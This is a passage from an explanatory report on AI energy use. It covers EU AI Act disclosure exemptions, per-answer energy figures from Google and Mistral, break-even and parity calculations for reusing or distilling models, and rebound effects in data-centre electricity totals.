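The other is an exemption for open models. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and basic information about it, don't have to draw up this documentation unless the model is in the most capable group. So providers often don't have to record the energy use of the models that outsiders can most easily adapt. A licence that restricts companies above a certain number of users does not qualify, which should exclude Meta's Llama licences because they require the very largest companies to ask for separate permission.

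Even covered providers may be able to leave the figure out. The Commission endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice that helps companies show they comply with the Act, and the code includes an exemption for missing energy data. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. He argued that the exemption breaks the law's binding text, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*.

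The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it on 8 October. She encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives for energy consumption data but did not order it to, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The rules on models had been enforceable for two months by then, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

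The Commission is also paying for a study of how to measure the energy that models use in training and in operation. It asked developers to submit their views by 15 May 2026, and their answers may help it design an energy label for AI, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). A label would require a rule for adapted models, because a fine-tuned model would look very efficient if its label left out the energy used to train the base model. However, the AI Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label, according to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*.

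### Two companies' figures for a single answer

The same choice arises when a company reports the energy or carbon behind one chatbot answer. Google reports 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps, which includes only the energy of running the model. *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (Pachot and Petit, 2026) uses this figure as the starting point for estimates of other models. An overview of measurement methods by the French government's Direction générale des Entreprises lists Google's approach under inference, while the Frugal AI framework covers both training and inference.

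The French company Mistral based its July 2025 life-cycle analysis of Mistral Large 2 on that framework. It reported a total of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for training the model and 18 months of use, and a separate figure of 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from its chatbot. The figure for one answer leaves out training, as Google's does. Unlike Google, Mistral also published a total that includes training, but it didn't separate training from use, so nobody outside the company can work out each answer's share of the training energy.

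Each request's share of the training energy depends on how many requests the model serves. Pachot and Petit estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took about 102 GWh to train and uses 2.8 watt-hours per request. Training adds about 10 watt-hours to each request if spread over 10 billion requests, or 1 watt-hour if spread over 100 billion. These inputs are very rough, since the same method puts the training of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.26 GWh, less than that of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter base model, which is hard to believe for a leading commercial model.

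An energy figure that excludes training is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to send one more prompt, apart from any effect of demand on the next model. It understates the service's total energy use because it leaves out everything used before the first prompt.

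## The energy of running reused models

However developers divide up the energy used to train a model, running it takes more, and reuse can raise that amount. A developer who adapts a large general model avoids a training run, but then sends every query through a model that is bigger than the job needs. In the earlier invented case, adapting a large model took 10 MWh less than training a small one. If the large model uses 0.1 watt-hours (Wh) more per query, that saving has gone after 100 million queries, and every later query adds to energy use. As a formula,

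net saving = (B − R) − queries × (g − s)

As before, B is the training energy without the large model, and R is the training energy with it. The general model uses energy g per query, and the small one would use s.

The gap between g and s comes largely from model size, since producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Willison, a software developer, quotes MIT Technology Review's estimates that a response took 114 joules (0.03 Wh) with Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) with the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 51 times as many parameters and used 59 times as much energy.

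Size predicts energy use less well when the models come from different developers. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran 86 open models on seven tests and found that parameter counts predicted energy use poorly. For 61 of the 82 setups in their main comparison, another setup scored at least as well with less energy. These 61 typically used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the better setup, and in one case 27 times as much.

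### General and task-specific models

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2024), the standard comparison, tested 88 models on ten tasks. Eighty did a single job, such as sorting film reviews or captioning images, and eight were general models that followed written instructions. For each task, a model answered 1,000 queries from each of three datasets, one at a time, and repeated the whole set ten times.

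The general models emitted more carbon on the three tasks where the two kinds were compared. All the tests ran on the same electricity grid, so the ratios of carbon emissions are also ratios of energy use.

| Task | Task-specific models (g of CO₂ per 1,000 queries) | General models (g of CO₂ per 1,000 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting reviews into good and bad | 0.32 | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Finding answers in a science text | 0.3 | 10 |
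| Summarising | 4 to 10 | 20 to 30 |

Luccioni and colleagues describe the gap on the first two tasks as several orders of magnitude, but in these examples it is between 8 and 33 times. The gap was narrower for summaries, and they attribute it mostly to model size, because the task-specific summarisers had at most 600 million parameters and the largest general model had 11 billion. The general models were also more accurate on average at sorting reviews, so some of the extra energy produced better results.

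In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) describe a test at the German Environment Agency that sorted 378 public comments about a nuclear waste site into 14 topics. They trained simple statistical classifiers on half of the comments and gave general language models only instructions. The language models used far more energy and were no more accurate. Reasoning models used the most energy and performed poorly. However, the comparison leaves out the energy used to train the classifiers, and the language models might have done better with a few examples in the prompt.

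### The parity point

Luccioni and colleagues also calculated parity points for four sizes of BLOOMz, a family of open general models whose training energy they could reconstruct from logs. They divided each model's training energy by its energy per query. The table shows the largest and smallest models.

| Model | Training and fine-tuning (MWh) | Energy per query (Wh) | Parity point (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
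| BLOOMz-7B | 59.3 | 0.100 | 593 million |
| BLOOMz-560M | 11.0 | 0.054 | 205 million |

If ten million people a day each sent one query, the larger model would reach parity in about two months.

Unlike a break-even count, a parity point doesn't show which model is the better choice. The small model reaches parity much sooner than the large one, but it uses less total energy for any number of queries. Doubling a model's energy use per query would halve the number of queries it takes to reach parity.

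The BLOOMz figures are also hard to apply to a modern chatbot. Luccioni and colleagues ran one query at a time, and their readings included the idle power of the other chips in the server, which probably explains why a model with 12 times as many parameters used only twice as much energy per query. Real services use their chips more fully, but a chatbot often writes hundreds of tokens per answer, while the test answers were one to about twelve tokens long.

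### Answers, sessions and tasks

Google published the best measurement of a working service. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines behind the Gemini apps in May 2025. The median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines, and 0.02 for cooling and other overhead. Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres gives 0.10 Wh.

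The 0.24 Wh figure approximates the energy of a median prompt. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that handled the median prompt. It avoided the overall average because little-used models and very long prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy. The average prompt therefore probably uses more than 0.24 Wh.

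Other estimates for ordinary chat are close. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated that a typical GPT-4o query uses about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of an older, widely repeated figure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 0.34 Wh without explaining the method.

Newer ways of using models take far more energy. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the whole server and the data centre's overhead. The last column applies these estimates to a hypothetical model that took 310 GWh to train, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's final training run.

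| Use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Parity point for a 310 GWh model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 912 billion answers |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 66 billion answers |
| Task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 2.1 billion tasks |
| Session with a coding agent | 321 | 41–1,200 | 970 million sessions |

At a billion short answers a day, running the model would take two and a half years to use as much energy as training it did, which is longer than a leading model usually stays current. At a billion agent tasks a day, it would take about two days.

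The agent figures are the least reliable in the table. They come from two people's own usage logs and depend on how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed. Agents do this constantly, and no provider discloses how much energy it takes. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites an analysis of GitHub's coding assistant in which the median request contained 68,000 tokens and the median reply 247. About 93% of the request was text stored from earlier steps. Long sessions use fairly little energy if rereading takes 1% of the energy of reading new text, but not if it takes 25%.

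In September 2026, the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that Luccioni co-founded, published estimates for individual commercial models under the name CLEER. Its researchers ran more than 2,400 tests on over 20 open models, matched closed models to open ones that perform similarly, and inferred their energy use from those. They could not do this for Gemini, which runs on Google's own chips, so they based the Gemini estimates on the energy figure that Google had published for its chips. They found that the choice of model can change the energy for the same task more than 30-fold. The most capable versions, such as Anthropic's Opus, used nearly four times as much as light ones such as Haiku. A typical agent session took 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy one over 100 times. (Bahi's figures imply a ratio of about 440, but they compare an agent's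 whole task with a single short answer.)

These are estimates, and CLEER's ratios between models don't reflect that some models write much more than others, because Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* gives every model the same number of tokens. Yang and Armour found that switching on reasoning in the same model raised its energy use 3.7-fold on average. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) reports that no AI company has published figures comparing its own models. Sustainable AI Group's chief executive, Boris Gamazaychikov, hopes that any company that disagrees with the estimates will prove it with data.

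CLEER also found no meaningful link between a model's release date and its energy use, while Google reports that its median prompt took 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier. These findings can both be true because CLEER compares models on identical work, whereas Google's figure also falls when the company moves prompts to smaller models. Elsworth and colleagues attribute part of the drop to distillation, in which Google uses its large models to help train lighter ones such as Gemini Flash.

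Google's use of distillation is probably the best case for a large model saving as much energy as its training used. The median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold to 0.24 Wh, from about 7.9 Wh. If distillation accounted for 1 Wh of that drop and Google served a billion such prompts a day, it would save 1 GWh a day and offset a 310 GWh training run in 310 days. However, Google does not say how much distillation contributed, and without a large teacher it might have trained the light models directly.

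### When a small model is worth making

A developer outside Google can make the same choice on a smaller scale, by calling a general model for every query or by training a small model on the general model's answers. If the general model writes N answers for training, and training the small model takes T, the small model uses less energy in total after

break-even count = (N × g + T) ÷ (g − s) queries

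Suppose the developer wants to sort messages by topic and has the general model label 10,000 of them to train a small classifier. At Google's figure of 0.24 Wh each, the labels take 2,400 Wh. Fine-tuning BERT on 50,000 film reviews took about 150 Wh, and Bahi's figure for running a small classifier is 0.0023 Wh per text. The classifier would then make up for the energy used to create it after 2,550 ÷ 0.238, or about 10,700 messages. The general model would probably use less than 0.24 Wh for a one-word label, but at 0.1 Wh the count rises only to 11,800. It stays close to 10,000 because the general model uses the same energy to label a message for training as for use.

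Writing whole answers is harder to hand over to a reused model. Lambert and Luccioni measured the energy of both training and running their OLMo 2 students. Running the three sizes took 0.27, 0.68 and 1.44 joules per token. The next table assumes 600 tokens per query, including the prompt. It multiplies these figures by 1.72, Google's ratio of total energy to AI-chip energy, to make them roughly comparable with the general model's. The energy to make each model includes the energy the teacher model used to write the training answers.

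| Small model (parameters) | Energy to make it (kWh) | Energy per answer (Wh) | Break-even against 0.24 Wh | Break-even against 0.34 Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.6 | 0.08 | 176,000 answers | 109,000 answers |
| 7 billion | 48.6 | 0.19 | 1.1 million answers | 335,000 answers |
| 13 billion | 70.0 | 0.41 | never | never |

The 13-billion-parameter model never breaks even because each of its answers takes more energy than a commercial chatbot's, although the commercial model is probably much larger. Lambert and Luccioni list an evaluation batch size of one in their settings, so the chip handled one text at a time, while a commercial service handles many at once.

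The counts for the other two are optimistic because they assume one training attempt, and few developers get a model right the first time. With ten training attempts on the same set of answers, the counts against 0.34 Wh rise to about 440,000 and 2.2 million. If the small model can do the job without reasoning and replaces a reasoning model that uses 4.7 Wh per answer, the original counts fall to about 6,200 and 10,800.

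Quality is a bigger problem than energy for the distilled models. The two smaller students scored 71% and 79% as high as their teacher. Lambert and Luccioni do not claim that running the students saves energy, because none of them matched a larger model trained on ordinary data.

A less capable model can also use more energy per successful task. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference*, a 2026 literature review, suggests measuring agents' energy use this way. Suppose a general agent uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten, while a small one uses 60 Wh and succeeds three times in ten. The general agent needs about 167 Wh per success and the small one 200 Wh.

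### Busy shared models and idle small ones

Per-query comparisons like these may favour the small model because they leave out the time it spends idle. A chip draws considerable power even when it has little to do, so a service that processes many people's queries together uses less energy on each. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations*, found that good serving software, which groups queries in this way, cut energy use by up to 73% compared with a basic setup. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, argues that running a model on one's own computer usually takes more energy per token than doing the same work in a data centre.

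A small model that gets few queries can easily use more energy on standby than on answering them. If it has its own chip, and the chip draws 100 watts on standby, that alone uses 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, as much as 10,000 of Google's median prompts. Suppose a company has 50 tasks, each with 200 queries a day. Sending them all to a general model would use 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day, while running 50 small models on separate chips would use at least 120. If the small models all shared one chip, they would still use about 3.2, counting standby and 0.08 watt-hours per answer. Each small model would also take more than two years to answer 176,000 queries, the number needed to recover the energy used to make it.

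So the reply is right for seldom-used tasks, at least when the small model needs a chip of its own. The simplest classifiers don't need one, because they can run on an ordinary processor that is already on for other work. A shared service is not always fully used either, since some of Google's own models get little use. Better use of machines also explains only a small part of Google's progress. Elsworth and colleagues credit it with a 1.4-fold reduction in energy per prompt, and improvements to the models with a 23-fold reduction.

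The advantage of sharing shrinks as a task gets more queries, because a small model can then keep its own chip busy. At 100,000 answers a day, the 1-billion-parameter model would use about 10 kilowatt-hours daily, including standby, and the general model would use about 24.

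## Whether savings per project lower total energy use

Suppose that adapting a large model takes less energy than the alternative on every project, even counting the energy of running it. Total energy use could still rise because of rebound, since people who can build AI more cheaply may build more of it. As a formula,

rebound = (expected saving − actual saving) ÷ expected saving

The expected saving is the energy people would save if they kept doing the same amount of work. The actual saving is that amount minus the energy used for any extra work they do.

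In a variation on the earlier invented case, 300 teams would each have used 12 MWh to train a small model from scratch. With a published base model, which took 1,000 MWh to train, each team needs only 2 MWh, so the expected saving is 3,000 MWh before subtracting the base model's training energy. The low energy requirement also attracts newcomers who would otherwise have built nothing, and each of them uses 2 MWh.

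| Newcomers | Extra energy (MWh) | Actual saving (MWh) | Rebound | Net saving after training the base model (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 2,000 |
| 450 | 900 | 2,100 | 30% | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% | 0 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 0 | 100% | −1,000 |
| 2,400 | 4,800 | −1,800 | 160% | −2,800 |

Rebound below 100% is partial, and some of the saving survives. Above 100%, people use more energy than they did before the improvement, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. Reuse can raise total energy use well before that point, because the saving also has to cover the base model's training. Using the earlier symbols, and counting only the teams that avoided a training run,

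break-even count = U ÷ ((B − R) × (1 − rebound))

If reusing the base model saves each team 10 MWh before rebound, 100 teams would offset the energy used to train it when there is no rebound. The number rises to 200 teams with 50% rebound and 1,000 with 90% rebound. At 100% rebound or more, no number of teams is enough.

The paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had increased coal use by making coal worth burning for new purposes. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his view that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to expect economical use of fuel to reduce consumption. According to *A Simple extension of Dematerialization Theory* (2016), some economists think greater efficiency inevitably raises total energy use, while others deny that this happens.

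Total energy use depends on how strongly demand responds to a lower cost. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for rebound in computing: an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand. If the energy per task falls to a tenth and people run five times as many tasks, total energy use halves instead of falling by 90%, a rebound of 44%. With ten times as many tasks, total use stays the same, and with fifteen times as many, it rises by half.

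Reuse probably allows more rebound than saving electricity alone. Electricity was only about 5–13% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, so a chip that used less power would barely change the cost of a project. Reuse also saves chip time, which costs much more than electricity, and a developer can spend the money saved on other computing.

### The forecast of a plateau

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, predicted in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) that the total carbon footprint of training would level off this decade and then fall, provided that everyone working on machine learning adopted four practices.

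| Practice | Reduction in energy | Reduction in carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a more efficient model design | 5–10 times | 5–10 times |
| Use chips made for machine learning | 2–5 times | 2–5 times |
| Use cloud data centres instead of one's own | 1.4–2 times | 1.4–2 times |
| Train where the electricity is cleanest | none | 5–10 times |
| All four together, at best | 100 times | 1,000 times |

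The evidence for the forecast included two comparisons of training energy. Training a translation model to the same quality as the 2017 Transformer took 83 times less energy four years later and emitted 747 times less CO₂. GLaM, a Google language model that came about 18 months after GPT-3, outperformed it with 2.8 times less training energy.

Machine learning accounted for 10–15% of Google's energy use during one week of April each year from 2019 to 2021, even though the company's use of machine learning was growing quickly. Patterson and colleagues took this as a strong sign that better technology had largely offset the extra work, and added that limited budgets may have helped.

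Google used 12.2 terawatt-hours (TWh; one TWh is a million MWh) in 2019 and 15.4 TWh in 2020, so if machine learning's share of that total stayed constant, its energy use grew by about 26% in a year. The 10% to 15% range for the share is too wide to show whether energy use actually grew. A rise from 10% to 15% would have nearly doubled it, while a fall from 15% to 10% would have reduced it.

GLaM is a small example of rebound. Patterson and colleagues note that training it only until it matched GPT-3 would have halved its energy use. GPT-3's training used 1,287 MWh and GLaM's used about 460, so a model matching GPT-3 would have used about 230. If Google's alternative was another run like GPT-3's, it could have saved about 1,060 MWh but saved about 830. The remaining 230 MWh, or 22% of the possible savings, went into a better model.

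The forecast has been accurate on efficiency but, so far, inaccurate on total energy use. Data centres worldwide used only 6% more energy in 2018 than in 2010, while their computing capacity grew by 550%, according to a study that Patterson and colleagues cite. Their consumption has since risen faster, growing by 12% a year over the five years to 2024, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. In 2025 it grew by 17%, and by 50% in data centres that specialise in AI, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

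These figures include much more than training, so they don't refute the forecast directly. But the largest training runs have also grown. Epoch AI's estimate of the energy used to train Grok 4 is about 240 times the energy used to train GPT-3 five years earlier. Google has continued to improve efficiency too, including the 33-fold reduction in energy for a median Gemini prompt. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites that reduction alongside Google's own warning that AI's growing energy demand may make it harder to cut emissions.

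Some of the four practices, such as moving to specialised chips or an efficient cloud data centre, can also work only once. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, even eliminating all overhead would cut energy use by only 17%.

Supporters of the forecast could reply that its condition was never met, since not everyone trains where power is clean, and that the decade has three years left. Both points are fair, but a condition that requires every developer to choose the cleanest grid was always hard to meet.

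### A decade of training runs

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2025) tested the optimistic case on individual models. It used Epoch AI's database of notable models, meaning those that advanced the state of the art or had a large influence. Of the 897 entries, 234 had enough information for an estimate, and more than half of those were language or speech models.

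For 131 models, the study calculated total chip time by multiplying the number of chips by the training time. For the other 103, it divided the training FLOP by the chip's peak speed and then by 0.27, the typical fraction of peak speed achieved in training among models where chip time could be calculated both ways. It assumed that chips drew their full rated power, then added the energy used by the rest of the server and the data centre's overhead. The carbon estimates used the electricity mix of the developer's country and included a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

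The worked example is OpenAI's GPT-4, estimated at 57 million GPU-hours, 32.8 GWh and about 15,000 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent. The method is far off for some models. It gives 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with a published figure of 50–80, because it assumed the wrong location and electricity mix. Rated power also overstates what chips draw, as Newkirk and colleagues found, but this affects the level of the estimates more than the trend.

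Training energy, carbon emissions and the use of scarce metals all rose exponentially between 2013 and 2025. Chips became much more efficient over the same period, yet models trained on more efficient chips tended to need more energy to train. Many developers still train small models, so a model's release date explains only 32% of the variation in training energy.

The rate of growth is less clear than the direction. The fitted slope corresponds to growth of about 37% a year if Morand and colleagues used natural logarithms, or roughly a doubling each year if they used base 10. The faster rate fits better with their test of cleaner power, in which they recalculated emissions as if the carbon from each kilowatt-hour had fallen by 25% every year from 2019. That decline would almost cancel growth of 37%, but emissions per model still rose clearly.

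Their evidence on software is weaker. They measured software efficiency as FLOP per parameter and expected this ratio to fall as designs improved, but it stayed level or rose. Training compute grows with the number of tokens, so the ratio mostly depends on how much text developers used. A model trained on ten times as much text looks ten times less efficient, even if its design is better and it reaches a quality no earlier model could.

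The study also describes the energy of single training runs without adding them up into a total for the field. It leaves out development compute and the energy of running the models. Thirty of the 234 models started from a base model, and for these the study counts only the additional training. Morand and colleagues don't compare these models with the rest, so their results can't show whether reuse slowed the rise.

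### Why rising energy use does not prove rebound

Morand and colleagues describe the growth as "consistent with rebound effect", which is about as strong a claim as the data allow. Establishing a rebound effect requires comparing the growth with what would have happened without the efficiency gain, which the data don't show.

Suppose a group of developers used 100 MWh a year. Their chips then became twice as efficient, and they now use 200 MWh a year to do four times as much computing. The size of the rebound depends on how much computing they would have done with the old chips, as the table shows.

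| Computing they would have done with the old chips | Energy that would have taken (MWh) | Expected saving (MWh) | Actual saving (MWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as much | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Three times as much | 300 | 150 | 100 | 33% |
| Twice as much | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| The same as before | 100 | 50 | −100 | 300% |

In all four cases, energy use doubles and the more efficient chips do more work. Telling the cases apart requires an estimate of demand, such as how much developers change their computing purchases when only the price changes.

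Demand for AI also grew because chatbots became popular, companies competed to have the best model, and investors were willing to fund them. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and it expects a further 75% increase in 2026. Some of this investment would surely have happened with less efficient chips. But investors expect a return partly because computing has become cheaper, so zero rebound is also implausible.

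Efficiency gains do not always backfire by raising total energy use. From 2010 to 2018, data centres' computing capacity grew more than sixfold while their energy use grew by 6%. The gains could have backfired only if energy use would have grown even less without them, which is hard to believe given how much computing capacity grew.

The case that AI is different rests mostly on business incentives. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford made it in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), a paper on the Jevons paradox in the debate about AI and the environment. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's systemic environmental risks, cites the paper for the claim that market pressures on AI companies strongly influence rebound. Companies that can do the same work with less computing have a strong incentive to use the computing they save to improve their products and win customers.

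The review also draws on the paper to distinguish direct from indirect rebound. Direct rebound occurs when a more efficient system gets more use, as when cheap fine-tuning leads to more fine-tuned models. Indirect rebound occurs when people spend the time or money they saved on something else that uses energy. For example, a company that saves $1 million by adapting an open model might spend it on a customer service chatbot, and an inventory of models would not link the chatbot to those savings.

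These arguments make some rebound likely, but they don't measure it. *Expert Assessment* says that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains, which increases resource use overall. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) is more cautious, saying that rebound can partly or fully offset savings and that growth may cancel them entirely. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* predicts that developers will use up even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency by making models reason for longer and serving them more widely. The past decade's totals can't confirm this prediction about future demand.

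### Savings when chips are scarce

A simpler argument for large rebound is that developers who can't get all the chips and power they want will use what one project saves on another. Many developers are in this position now. The IEA reports shortages of grid connections, manufacturing capacity and chips, and expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027.

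Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and enough work to keep them busy all year. At 1.36 kilowatt-hours per GPU-hour, the rate for Olmo 3's pretraining, they use about 119 GWh. One team adapts an existing model instead of pretraining its own, which frees 2,000 chips for several months. Other teams have been waiting for chips and start using them the same day. The company still uses about 119 GWh, but it gets extra experiments or faster service, much like the capacity that AlphaEvolve recovered at Google.

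In this situation, rebound is about 100%. It can't go much higher in the short run, because the company has no more chips to switch on. If chips are the limit, making each one draw less power for the same work cuts electricity use, but if the grid connection is the limit, the company can use the spare power to install more chips. Reuse frees both chip time and power, so under either limit the company can use them for other work.

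The same reasoning applies to the energy used to train a large base model. If its developer had cancelled the training, other work would have used the chips instead. While chips are scarce, neither training the model nor reusing it changes total electricity use much. Sharing a model may still let people do more useful work with the same electricity, but comparing the MWh used and saved can't show whether it does.

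Savings per project can still lower total energy use, because chips are not always busy, even at large companies. Morand and colleagues assumed that servers are in use half of the time, based on data from Meta. Some of that idle time is probably spare capacity for busy hours, which a training job can't always use. Smaller developers often have more idle capacity. At a university whose one GPU is busy 30% of the time, skipping a training run leaves the GPU idle, which saves electricity.

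Scarcity also doesn't last forever, and companies order chips based on the work they expect. If reuse reduces the computing they need, they may eventually order fewer chips. If it makes AI more useful and profitable, they may order more, which makes backfire possible. Companies don't publish what they do with freed computing time or how it affects their orders, so any estimate of the long-run effect is a guess.

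### What data-centre totals show

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. In April 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, and that consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple.

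The November edition of the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook slightly raised the projection for data centre electricity demand in 2030, to about 1,000 TWh under the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The agency had projected 945 TWh in April 2025, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025).

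Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the outlook's carbon figures. If electricity use doubles and emissions rise by 70%, average emissions per kilowatt-hour will fall by about 15%, much less than the five- to tenfold reduction that Patterson and colleagues expected from choosing locations with clean electricity. The outlook expects natural gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States in 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

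The IEA estimates that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that applied to everything AI data centres do, their 50% growth in electricity use would mean that they did at least fifteen times as much work in 2025 as in 2024. But AI companies reported only about three times as many users. Part of the gap may come from a shift to more demanding tasks, since the agency says that video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Another part is training, which the totals don't separate from use.

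Growth like this could come from backfire, if lower costs created most of the new demand, or from rapid adoption that would have happened anyway. The totals also include email, video streaming and everything else that data centres do. The IEA estimates that AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy in other industries by 2035 if people overcome the barriers to using it, but this is separate from any savings from reusing models.

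Most savings from reuse are too small to see in the totals. Consumption rose by about 70 TWh between 2024 and 2025. If the five companies in the earlier example had shared one training run on the scale of Grok 4, they would have saved about 1.2 TWh, less than 2% of that increase. If sharing had also spared them experiments in the same proportion as Olmo 3's, they would have saved about 8 TWh, or 11%. The IEA's revisions could hide even that saving. Its projection for 2030 rose by about 50 TWh between April and November 2026.
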